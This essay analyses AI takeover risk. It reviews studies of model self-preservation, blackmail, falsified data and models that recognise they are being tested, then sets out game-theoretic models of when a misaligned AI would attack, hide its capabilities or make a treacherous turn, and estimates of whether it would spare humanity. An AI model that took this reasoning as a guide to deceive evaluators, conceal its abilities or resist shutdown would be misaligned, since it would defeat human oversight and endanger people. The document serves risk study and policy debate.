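The other studies weaken some of these points. *SurvAIval* covers many tasks and finds self-preservation in models from several developers, and Anthropic's scenarios involved serious harm, including a death. But none of these studies tested whether a model would accept shutdown to prevent a catastrophe. Some of the motives they found might make a model more willing to accept it. An agent that keeps a clinic's notes against orders may be doing so for the patients' sake, and the same concern would favor shutting down if continuing to run would kill them.

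Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent wants from what it wants once someone has made a request. His dog would like to eat something disgusting, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to keep running and still shut down when asked, either because it respects people's wishes or because the request suggests that something is going wrong. He uses this distinction to challenge a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that under certain assumptions an agent will interfere with its shutdown button whenever it prefers the result. The distinction also limits what we can conclude from *SurvAIval*, because its simulated human usually left the decision to the agent and then stayed silent. Agents might comply much more often with a clear and urgent order.

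This argument works only if the system cares about people's wishes or trusts their judgment. The false labels are a reason for concern, because those models overrode their instructions after trusting their own judgment more. A superintelligence confident in a mistaken view of what is good might treat an urgent request to shut down as another error to work around.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for self-preservation, and for loss of control overall, "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use.

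### Models that recognize a test

Low rates of misbehavior are less comforting because models can tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real before acting. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

Apollo Research had the same concern about GPT-6 Astra. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of runs across Apollo's tests, depending on how long Astra could think, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Transformer, a publication about AI, raised the possibility that Astra was only pretending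 to be well behaved. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if Astra was not pretending, it could have passed many of the published tests without being better aligned.

OpenAI's best answer comes from its replay of staff coding tasks. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this filter catches only the suspicions that models write down, and OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

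Recognizing a test doesn't always improve behavior. In *SurvAIval*, Kimi K3 called 95% of the episodes a test in its reasoning and still showed self-preservation in 29%. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. GPT-6.1 Astra is presumably at least as good at spotting tests as its predecessor, but it still failed them. Models like these are not reliably hiding bad behavior from their developers, but a system that could do so would get the same test results as one that behaved well.

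A better experiment would change only whether a model believes someone is testing it, much as Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. Records of real use would also help, because a model that behaves well only in tests should misbehave more outside them. However, Uuk and colleagues suspect that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly.

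## When attacking humanity would be rational

Tests can't show what a misaligned system would do with a real chance to seize power, but we can ask when it would have good reason to try. A system that was certain to win without any loss to itself, and that cared nothing for people, would have little reason to hold back. The case is harder to judge if the system might lose, because the answer then depends on whether it could survive without people, how likely an attack would be to succeed, and what it could gain by cooperating.

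### Whether an AI could kill everyone and survive

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team tried to disprove its hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team defined extinction as the death of every human and examined only whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

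The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. It concluded that extinction would be possible but very hard to cause, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. It could not rule out pathogens, although an AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Heating the planet could cause extinction in principle, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as writing that it is unclear how AI would help bring this about.

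In every scenario, the AI would need a goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The biggest obstacle at present may be that an AI needs people to maintain it. Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, replies that the AI would then probably stop working too, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. AI processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced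 engineers.

A superintelligence might work out how to do all this itself, but if it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tried. If it practiced beforehand, people would be more likely to notice, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than a bad motive.

Better robots would weaken this argument. In a separate publication, RAND warns that a single software update could make millions of robots act for a hostile AI. AI Impacts points out that a capable body isn't enough, since most people have working hands but can't make a processor. But a superintelligence would presumably learn such skills much faster than people, so a shortage of robots and factories would probably hold it back for longer than a lack of skill.

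The argument also assumes that the AI is in a hurry. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems come to power and keep the surviving people comfortable. The systems then quietly build enough robots to run the whole economy, and destroy humanity only when they no longer need people. By that time, people have lost the power to investigate what the systems are doing. An AI that depends on human labor therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive until it can replace them, but much less reason to leave them in charge.

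RAND's study doesn't address this possibility, because it covers how an AI could kill everyone, not how it could first take control. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take its time over anything else it wanted to do. The comparison makes this look too easy, since the German army had already invaded and could occupy the country afterwards. An AI would need an equivalent of that army, such as robots or human supporters. Still, a takeover is clearly easier to achieve than extinction, and more relevant to a system that still needs people.

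### When an attack pays

Suppose victory is worth 1 to the AI, defeat is worth 0, and coexistence with people is worth some number *c* in between. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, its average value is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, or *p*. The attack is better than coexistence only if *p* is greater than *c*.

Suppose that people offer the AI a quarter of all resources, while victory would give it everything. If every unit of resources is equally valuable to the AI, *c* is 0.25, and attacking is rational if the chance of success is more than 25%. If the value of resources rises only with their square root, *c* is √0.25, or 0.5, and the chance must be more than 50%. The AI has less to gain from the other three-quarters in this case because the first quarter already provides half the value of having everything.

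| Share offered to the AI | Chance of success needed if value is linear | Chance needed if value rises with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 81% | 81% | 90% |

If a system's utility is the square root of its share of all resources, an offer of 1% would be enough to deter it from attacking when its chance of success is below 10%. If it were 90% sure of winning, people would have to offer it 81%. A system with a goal that is easy to complete, such as making 32 paperclips, might be deterred by an offer of almost nothing.

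The value of coexistence also depends on whether the AI expects people to keep their word. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that they will honor the offer of a quarter and a 60% chance that they will shut it down, the thresholds fall from 25% and 50% to 10% and 20%. If it is certain that they will shut it down whatever it does, *c* is 0, and even a tiny chance of success makes attacking rational. A misaligned system could therefore be dangerous long before it was likely to win.

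The damage a war would cause makes attacking less attractive. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, victory would be worth only 0.8 to the linear system, so attacking would be rational only if the chance of success were above 31%, instead of 25%. If the AI also cared about the people it would harm, victory would be worth even less.

Even when attacking now beats coexistence, waiting to attack may be better than both. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning today and expects a 95% chance next year, and it values coexistence at 0.5 on a scale where losing is 0 and winning is 1. It should wait unless people are more than about 37% likely to discover its intentions and stop it in the meantime. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's treacherous turn.

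### When both sides can strike first

People can also act first by shutting the AI down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which people either trust the AI or try to stop it, while the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would gain by fighting people who trust it, conflict is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. People who understood the AI's incentives would therefore try to stop it before it had done anything wrong.

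In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law makes such a conflict likely. They point out that an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system is even moderately misaligned, the company has a strong reason to replace or retrain it, and the government would help if the system resisted. The system therefore has reason to disempower everyone who could interfere, not only its owner. The table gives the payoffs in their model, where a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it.

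| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for it in both cases, and the same is true for people. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

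Salib and Goldstein invented these numbers, and only their order matters. The model covers AI systems with roughly human-level power, within a wide range, because people can switch off weaker systems and much stronger ones may have nothing to fear. It also treats humanity and AI as one player each. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, including some in which peace is easier to reach.

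In the model, promising the AI that nobody will delete it could help, but the result depends on the exact payoffs. If people still made the AI work for them but treated it better, it might get 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. People would get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, leaving people with less than 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, and an AI that people leave alone does best by attacking them. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people would have to give something up to keep it and could repeal it later.

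### Why a bargain might hold

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then sell a cure for a disease in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Each trade would leave both sides better off, so both would have a reason to keep the peace. Over many years, the gains could be worth far more than anything either side could win by attacking.

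In the earlier inequality, trade raises the value of coexistence. If cooperation made total resources three times as large as what a victorious AI could have alone, a linear system would value a quarter of the total at 0.75. It would need more than a 75% chance of success to attack. But peace would still depend on trust, because a side that expected the other to attack would do best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help partly by signaling that people intended to cooperate.

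People could have something to sell even if AI were better at every task. Suppose an AI can repair a server in one hour but could use that hour to do research worth $1,000. If a person takes ten hours to make the repair, the AI gains by paying them anything less than $100 an hour. Economists call this comparative advantage. Trade can become more valuable as the AI becomes more capable, because the AI's time becomes more valuable.

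Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI startup Mechanize, argues that a misaligned AI would more likely negotiate a settlement than fight, since fighting usually leaves both sides worse off than a compromise. A very capable system could become rich lawfully and would have little reason to attack people too weak to threaten it. It might also want to preserve property rights, since more advanced systems could one day take its own property.

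Salib and Goldstein show why a compromise is possible in principle. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each would expect 40% from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%.

### Why the terms could be bad for people

A bargain that both sides prefer to war can still be terrible for the weaker side. The table extends the calculation to stronger AI systems.

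| AI's chance of winning | Resources a war would destroy | What people could get in a bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 1% | About 1–2% |

In the last row, people could lose control of nearly everything even if Barnett is right that the AI would negotiate. A small share of a much richer world might be enough for them to live well, but the AI would largely set the terms.

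*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) develops this objection in a formal model. Bargaining guarantees people only what they would get if talks failed, which can be less than they had before AI existed. An AI that could outbid people for land and energy might reduce that fallback without violence.

In the model, people have two kinds of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them. The AI may need what they supply, and they may be able to inflict losses on it if bargaining fails. The AI would agree to leave people as well off as they were before AI only if its losses from both, as a share of what it could produce, exceeded the share of resources people need for that. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth as much. The AI would leave them that tenth only if it would lose more than a tenth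 of its potential output by forgoing their cooperation and fighting them.

Both kinds of leverage could shrink. Robots that do human work would reduce the AI's need for people. If the damage people could do stayed the same while the AI's output grew tenfold, the damage would be one-tenth as large relative to output. Mohseni assumes these changes will happen as AI becomes more capable rather than deriving them from the model. If new tasks for people kept appearing, as some economists expect, the AI might always need people.

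Comparative advantage doesn't fully answer this objection. It shows that people can add something of value, but they would have to add more than they need to live on. If the energy and land that support a person for ten hours could instead run an AI for longer than the hour the server repair takes, the AI would gain by taking them. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could break down in this way. They reply that a powerful AI might remove the shortage, for instance by developing fusion power, and that only an extremely powerful system would gain nothing from trade and risk nothing in war.

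Mohseni's condition seems more relevant, because an AI doesn't need to be nearly omnipotent for people to use more resources than their help is worth to it. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work, even though the animals could still pull a plow.

Leverage also wouldn't protect everyone equally. If an AI needs an input that many groups can supply, those groups will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips, could get much more. Whether everyone else benefited would depend on how that group treated them.

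### Promises from a growing power

Political scientists have long asked why rational states fight when both sides would save lives and money by agreeing to the likely outcome in advance. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?* summarizes James Fearon's 1995 answer. States may fight because each hides its real strength, or because at least one can't credibly promise to keep an agreement. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that both problems are especially likely between people and AI.

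A shift in power shows how a promise can fail. Suppose that people would have an 80% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance next year, and that a war would destroy a fifth of all resources in either case:

1. Fighting today would give people 64% of all resources on average (80% of the remaining four-fifths).
2. Next year the AI could expect 64% from a war, so it would have no reason to leave people more than 36%.
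3. If the AI promised today to leave them 65% next year, both sides would gain from a kept promise. But once the AI was stronger, it would do better by breaking it.

People therefore have reason to attack now, and an AI that expects this has reason to attack first or to hide how strong it is becoming. When war would be this destructive, an agreement is possible if people's chance of winning will fall by no more than 25 percentage points, but a larger fall rules one out unless something forces the AI to keep its promise.

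Salib and Goldstein call this a *Thucydides Trap*, after the ancient historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on fear of Athens's growing power. They think trade avoids the trap because both sides gain from it. This works while trade stays valuable, but the AI could break the agreement once it no longer needed people. Mohseni recommends making binding arrangements while people can still halt the development of more independent AI. Later arrangements would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, and the AI might find ways around enforcement.

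Hidden strength is just as serious a problem. Goldstein expects people to misjudge AI systems because their capabilities are hard to measure and their internal workings hard to interpret. Mohseni adds that a system may have reason to hide its capabilities. Suppose that people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that continuing is worth 100 to such a system. If tests would expose its concealment 60% of the time, hiding its ability is worthwhile as long as it loses less than 40 by doing so. This holds even for a well-aligned system that values continuing. Concealment would then not prove bad intentions, and a policy of halting AI for its capability alone would encourage systems to hide what they can do.

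Attacking first isn't necessarily people's best option, even when an AI is becoming dangerous. According to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), Totschnig argues that when each side could destroy the other, people should surrender first if the AI is likely enough to be cooperative. He considers the required probability rather moderate. But if people had misjudged the AI, surrender would be very hard to reverse, because they couldn't enforce any arrangement once it had surpassed them.

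### How the speed of growth changes the choice

A fast rise in capability makes most of these problems worse. A developer with a three-month lead has a system about 19% more capable than its nearest rival's if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. With faster growth, the leading system would face weaker opposition, and people would have less time to discover its goals. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* identifies rapid, discontinuous increases in AI capability as one reason the two sides might be unable to make credible agreements.

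If the AI's rise is slow, power also shifts slowly, and the AI could compensate people each year for the small amount of bargaining power they lose, so neither side might ever have a reason to fight. But people could still end up disempowered, because their chance of winning a war could fall from 80% to 20%, at which point a bargain would leave them with between 16% and 36% of all resources.

It would also give people more warnings, though they might not act on them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that governments have no common framework for analyzing such incidents and that there is no clear consensus on the best warning signs. Extra time helps only if people use it to agree on what counts as a warning and how to respond.

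A slow rise would probably bring several AI systems of similar strength, which could make an attack by any one of them less likely to succeed. But they might join forces and divide the gains, and competition could favor the less scrupulous ones. In Mohseni's model, AI systems that keep more resources spread faster. If well-behaved systems leave 10% of their resources to people, misaligned systems that leave nothing will spread unless their expected penalties are at least 10%. A 40% penalty with a 50% chance of detection would be enough, since the expected loss is 20%. But if AI systems also do the monitoring, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread. With these numbers, misaligned systems die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above half.

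A fast rise to superintelligence has one advantage for people if it comes mainly from better software. The number of robots, power plants and chip factories would barely have changed, so a new superintelligence might outthink everyone and still need people to keep it running. That would give it a strong reason to cooperate at first, or at least to appear to. If AI improved slowly enough for robots to take over most physical work first, people might lose this protection before a superintelligence arrived.

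## Whether a system that had won would let people live

Suppose a misaligned AI system has taken effectively all power and has enough robots and factories that it no longer needs human workers. People have lost control of their future, but they are not necessarily dead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a process able to devastate the world's institutions would need another way to kill all the survivors. A superintelligence in full control could probably find one, so whether anyone lived would depend mainly on what it wanted.

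### Why an indifferent system might kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it were completely indifferent to people and had goals it could achieve better with more resources.

One reason a system that had won might kill people is that it could use the energy in living things to think faster or to launch spacecraft sooner. Launching sooner would let it reach more galaxies, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach.

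As in Soares's earlier model with Benson-Tilsen, the AI would have no reason to leave this energy behind just because space contains far more. Using the sun could also kill everyone without the AI attacking anyone, because Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a *Dyson sphere*.

Survivors would also be a risk to the system, because people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could be a serious rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this, especially since they would try to evade the monitoring.

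Being useful might protect people for a while. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that is stronger than people and wants their resources, but takes only part of what they make because taking everything would reduce its future income. But Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to find a better use for the atoms in people's bodies. He notes that horses are still around, now that machines do their work, because some people like them. An AI would similarly have to like having people around more than it would like whatever else it could make from the same matter. Soares thinks getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the right goals altogether.

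### What it would cost to leave people alive

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Soares's post. He thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he also thinks Soares's reasons do little to explain why the chance isn't 1%. Soares didn't estimate how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guesses that doing so would increase the AI's total resources by between a trillionth and a billionth.

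The energy in living things is a negligible part of this. At 100 million joules per square meter, all life on land contains about as much energy as the sun gives off in 40 millionths of a second.

Delay would be a larger loss for the AI. An AI that built up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect, which Christiano considers a much more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year. Since galaxies move out of reach over billions of years, a month's delay makes very little difference. A month is one part in 120 billion of ten billion years.

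Guarding against a rival superintelligence would also take few resources. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to well below one in a billion. Another commenter adds that providing several superintelligent guards for every person would not take much compared with keeping that person alive.

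Two later estimates are similar. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), calculated the share of the sun's light that falls on Earth. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimated the share of resources needed for several ways of keeping people alive. The last column of the table applies each share to today's world output, which is roughly $100 trillion a year.

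| What the AI does | Cost as a share of its resources | Same share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a gap in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight reaches Earth | 0.45 billionths of the sun's output | $45,000 a year |
| Avoids wrecking Earth's environment | Probably less than a billionth | Less than $100,000 a year |
| Scans people's brains and runs them as software | Perhaps a trillionth | $100 a year |

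Christiano observes that humanity spends far more than $100 a year on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. If leaving people alive takes so few resources, even a slight preference for their survival or their deaths could decide the matter.

Yudkowsky objects to a cruder argument, that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. He compares asking it for Earth's share of the sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to give it to any particular stranger. If he gave $77 each to randomly chosen causes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion, and there are far more possible causes than that.

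This is right, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who also thinks the AI would need some motive to leave people alive. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely that motive is. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did have such a motive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

### Why people might die even if survival is cheap

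Christiano gives three other reasons why people might die, and he thinks each is more likely than an AI killing everyone because it doesn't care about them at all.

The one he considers most likely is a war between powerful AI systems. An AI with no rivals would gain almost nothing by finishing its factories two days sooner, but in a war those two days could be decisive. If each side's industry doubled every week, a two-day lead would make one side about 22% larger than the other. An AI that stopped to protect people might therefore lose, so sparing them could take far more than a billionth of its resources.

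Christiano's second reason is that the AI might be too weak to be safe from human resistance. It might threaten to kill large numbers of people unless humans backed down, and then carry out the threat. Or killing people might be its only reliable way to stop them from fighting back. A system that could barely win might therefore be more deadly than one that could win easily.

The AI might also have preferences that conflict with human survival. It could want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data center, be unwilling to accept even a short delay, or dislike people.

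Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, Christiano's main reason for thinking people might be killed mostly no longer applies. A fast rise in capability might even make the winner secure enough to leave people alive, while a slower one could lead to a war between rivals that kills people.

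Soares also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But if the AI replaced people with an improved imitation, he would not count that as survival.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. He defines extinction as every human dying because of the takeover within 300 years of it. He also counts people as dead if the AI changes them without their consent in a way they would consider as bad as death.

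Most of the calculation concerns industrial expansion, which Greenblatt thinks would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it:

1. There is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive.
2. There is about a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough. Greenblatt lowers this to 15% because the AI might care about people a good deal more than slightly.
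3. The chance that the AI has a reason and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. He raises this to about 75%, because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.
4. In the other 25% of cases, industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. In 15% of all cases, it kills everyone.

Greenblatt gives several examples of how a slight reason to spare people could fail. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of everything it values. Several AIs might be competing in an industrial race, where any that slowed down to protect people would fall behind. Or the AI might never get around to protecting people. He notes that people and organizations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that need few resources and have little to do with the rest of their work.

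He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Kills a large share of people in another 10% of cases |
| An active wish to kill people | 4% | Kills many people in another 4% of cases |
| The takeover itself | 5% | Kills about 25% of people on average, including cases of extinction |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects an average of 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of all people. That average covers very different outcomes, from everyone dying to nearly everyone living.

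Much of the 85% in the first step comes from possible trade with distant civilizations. Aliens the AI met later might reward it for having kept people alive. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) suggests that a civilization that kept control of its own AI could simulate worlds like ours and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that spared the people in its world. An AI that valued all planets equally would gain more by leaving Earth alone if it thought the chance that it was in such a simulation was above 1 in 11. Soares objects that these civilizations may be extremely rare and might prefer to use their planets for something else.

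### Which numbers matter most

Greenblatt doesn't explain exactly how he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. But 15% is also the chance that the AI has no reason to keep people alive, and he expects everyone to die in that case, so a simplified version of his calculation can treat the two as equal. The chance that people survive all three causes of extinction is then 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of extinction. The table shows how changing one input affects that figure.

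| Change | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An active wish to kill is twice as likely to cause extinction | 26% |
| The takeover itself is twice as likely to cause extinction | 27% |
| The AI is twice as likely to have no reason to keep people alive | 36% |
| Trade gives the AI no reason, so it has to care about people itself | 54–68% |
| The AI has only a 10–15% chance of having any reason | 86–91% |

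The fifth row uses Greenblatt's figures. In different comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he puts the chance that an AI would itself care enough about people at about 50% and about 35%. Someone who agreed with him about everything except trade should therefore think extinction more likely than not. The last row uses the estimate of a reader who thought Greenblatt's reasoning sensible but put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" for any of his reasons at no more than 10–15%. Changing this one input can move the result most of the way from Greenblatt's conclusion to Yudkowsky's.

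The average share of people who die also depends heavily on how violent the takeover is. If the takeover killed half of all people on average instead of a quarter, without making extinction more likely, that share would rise from about half to about two-thirds.

Greenblatt bases his figure for deaths in the takeover partly on the history of coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several commenters object that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI might not. One of them thinks an engineered virus would be an obvious choice for an AI only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole, because the virus would remove most of the opposition at once. Greenblatt replies that mass killing early on could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could gradually build its power. By the time it could kill most people safely, it might gain very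 little by doing so.

These figures are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the post low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He later became more pessimistic about industrial expansion and raised his estimate of the chance that it would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses a very different method, comparing superhuman AI with groups of broadly similar events. AI control of the world looked far more likely than human extinction in that comparison, which was also rough but likewise suggests that takeover and extinction need separate estimates.

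Greenblatt doubts that the answer should change what people do now, because a takeover would disempower humanity and probably make the long-term future much worse, whether the chance of extinction afterward is 10% or 90%. Soares likewise thinks it matters far less whether a few people survive in some corner of the universe than whether the future as a whole goes well.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

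In his first step, Greenblatt assumes that an AI with slight concern for people would give up a small amount of resources to keep them alive. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that this doesn't follow. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to the same universe without them, and still let everyone die because it would rather have one more galaxy.

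Suppose that the AI can reach a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, and that keeping Earth livable would mean giving up one galaxy, only a billionth of its resources. Suppose also that it values each human life at 1 point and each star at 1,000, as in an example from a reader of Greenblatt's post. All eight billion people are then worth as much to it as eight million stars, so it would not give up 100 billion stars to keep them alive. It would not even scan their brains if that took a trillionth of its resources, which is 100 million stars.

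An AI that reserved a billionth of whatever it had for people would give up the galaxy and let everyone live, and it would do the same if the universe were a thousand times larger. In a large universe, sparing people takes only a tiny share of what the AI could have, but this helps them only if its concern for them grows with its wealth. If it instead compares their lives with the number of stars it would lose, a larger universe makes their position worse, because the same month's delay would lose it more stars.

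Greenblatt answers that he means the kind of concern that grows with wealth. An AI that cares slightly, in his sense, would still spend between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources on people after learning that it was enormously rich. He would call the attitude to apples in the example a slight preference instead. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would not spare anyone. But people often have other motives. Greenblatt thinks that even fairly utilitarian people, who try to produce as much good as possible, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

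The commenters were not persuaded. One called this a human insensitivity to large numbers and thought a superintelligence would be unlikely to share it, because such insensitivity would interfere with many of the AI's other abilities. Another pointed out that the AI might care slightly about an enormous number of things, so people might have to compete with all the others for its resources, even if it was willing to spend a small share on each.

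The peaches-and-apples objection shows that we can't conclude an AI would spare people just because it would lose little by doing so. To support a figure as high as 85%, Greenblatt needs reasons to expect that the AI would have the right kind of motive, or that an outside party would offer it enough to make up for the loss. But the objection assumes that the AI assigns a value to everything and compares the values. Some motives work more like rules. For example, a person who won't kill a neighbor for his house usually won't do it for a bigger house either.

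One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AI systems trained on human culture to develop a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such systems would leave existing people alone, though they would not want to create people if none existed. Christiano similarly thinks that preferences form in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI could end up caring a little about the civilization that created it. Current models seem to treat some requests as off-limits, although many of them broke an obvious moral rule under pressure in Anthropic's blackmail tests.

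If an AI has taken over, that is evidence against its having a strong rule of this kind. A reader of Greenblatt's post argues that an AI whose developers had made it care about people in a lasting way probably would not have seized power. This should lower anyone's estimate of the chance that the AI would spare people, but a weaker or stranger form of concern could permit a takeover and still rule out mass killing. An AI might think it right to take charge of people but not to kill them. The models that mislabeled transcripts to protect their ethical values did something similar on a very small scale.

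Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an AI that cared slightly about people would probably care in the wrong way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's companion site, they argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any preference it had about people. A person who wanted to preserve nature might still, with enough power, remove the parasites that cause animals the most pain. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly change it. If it wanted people to get what they wish for, it might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples to show how many ways there are to care slightly about people, not as predictions.

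Greenblatt thinks an AI that cared about people at all would naturally consider their stated wishes, including the wish not to be killed or scanned. He estimates that keeping their bodies alive would take only slightly more resources than scanning their brains. Soares doubts that an AI's concern for people would take this form. We have no direct evidence about how a superintelligence would interpret human wishes, but today's language models usually understand that people don't want to die. An AI that had kept even a slight wish to respect what people want would be unlikely to miss that.

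The examples from Yudkowsky and Soares are also better evidence that survivors would have bad lives than that no one would survive. People who had to live by the values of the 2020s forever would still be alive. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. That conclusion depends much more on their view that an AI would probably not care about people at all than on these examples.

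Part of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Scanning people's brains, destroying their bodies and running the scans in a simulation might take the fewest resources of any way to keep people in existence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI might keep people only as stored records. Greenblatt counts a scan as survival if the person agreed to it or would accept it after thinking it over, and he counts a record that never runs as death. Someone who thinks a running copy is not the same person would count many of the scanned people as dead too. Even people the AI kept physically alive might spend the rest of their lives in shelters while it boiled the oceans.

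## How the steps combine into a probability

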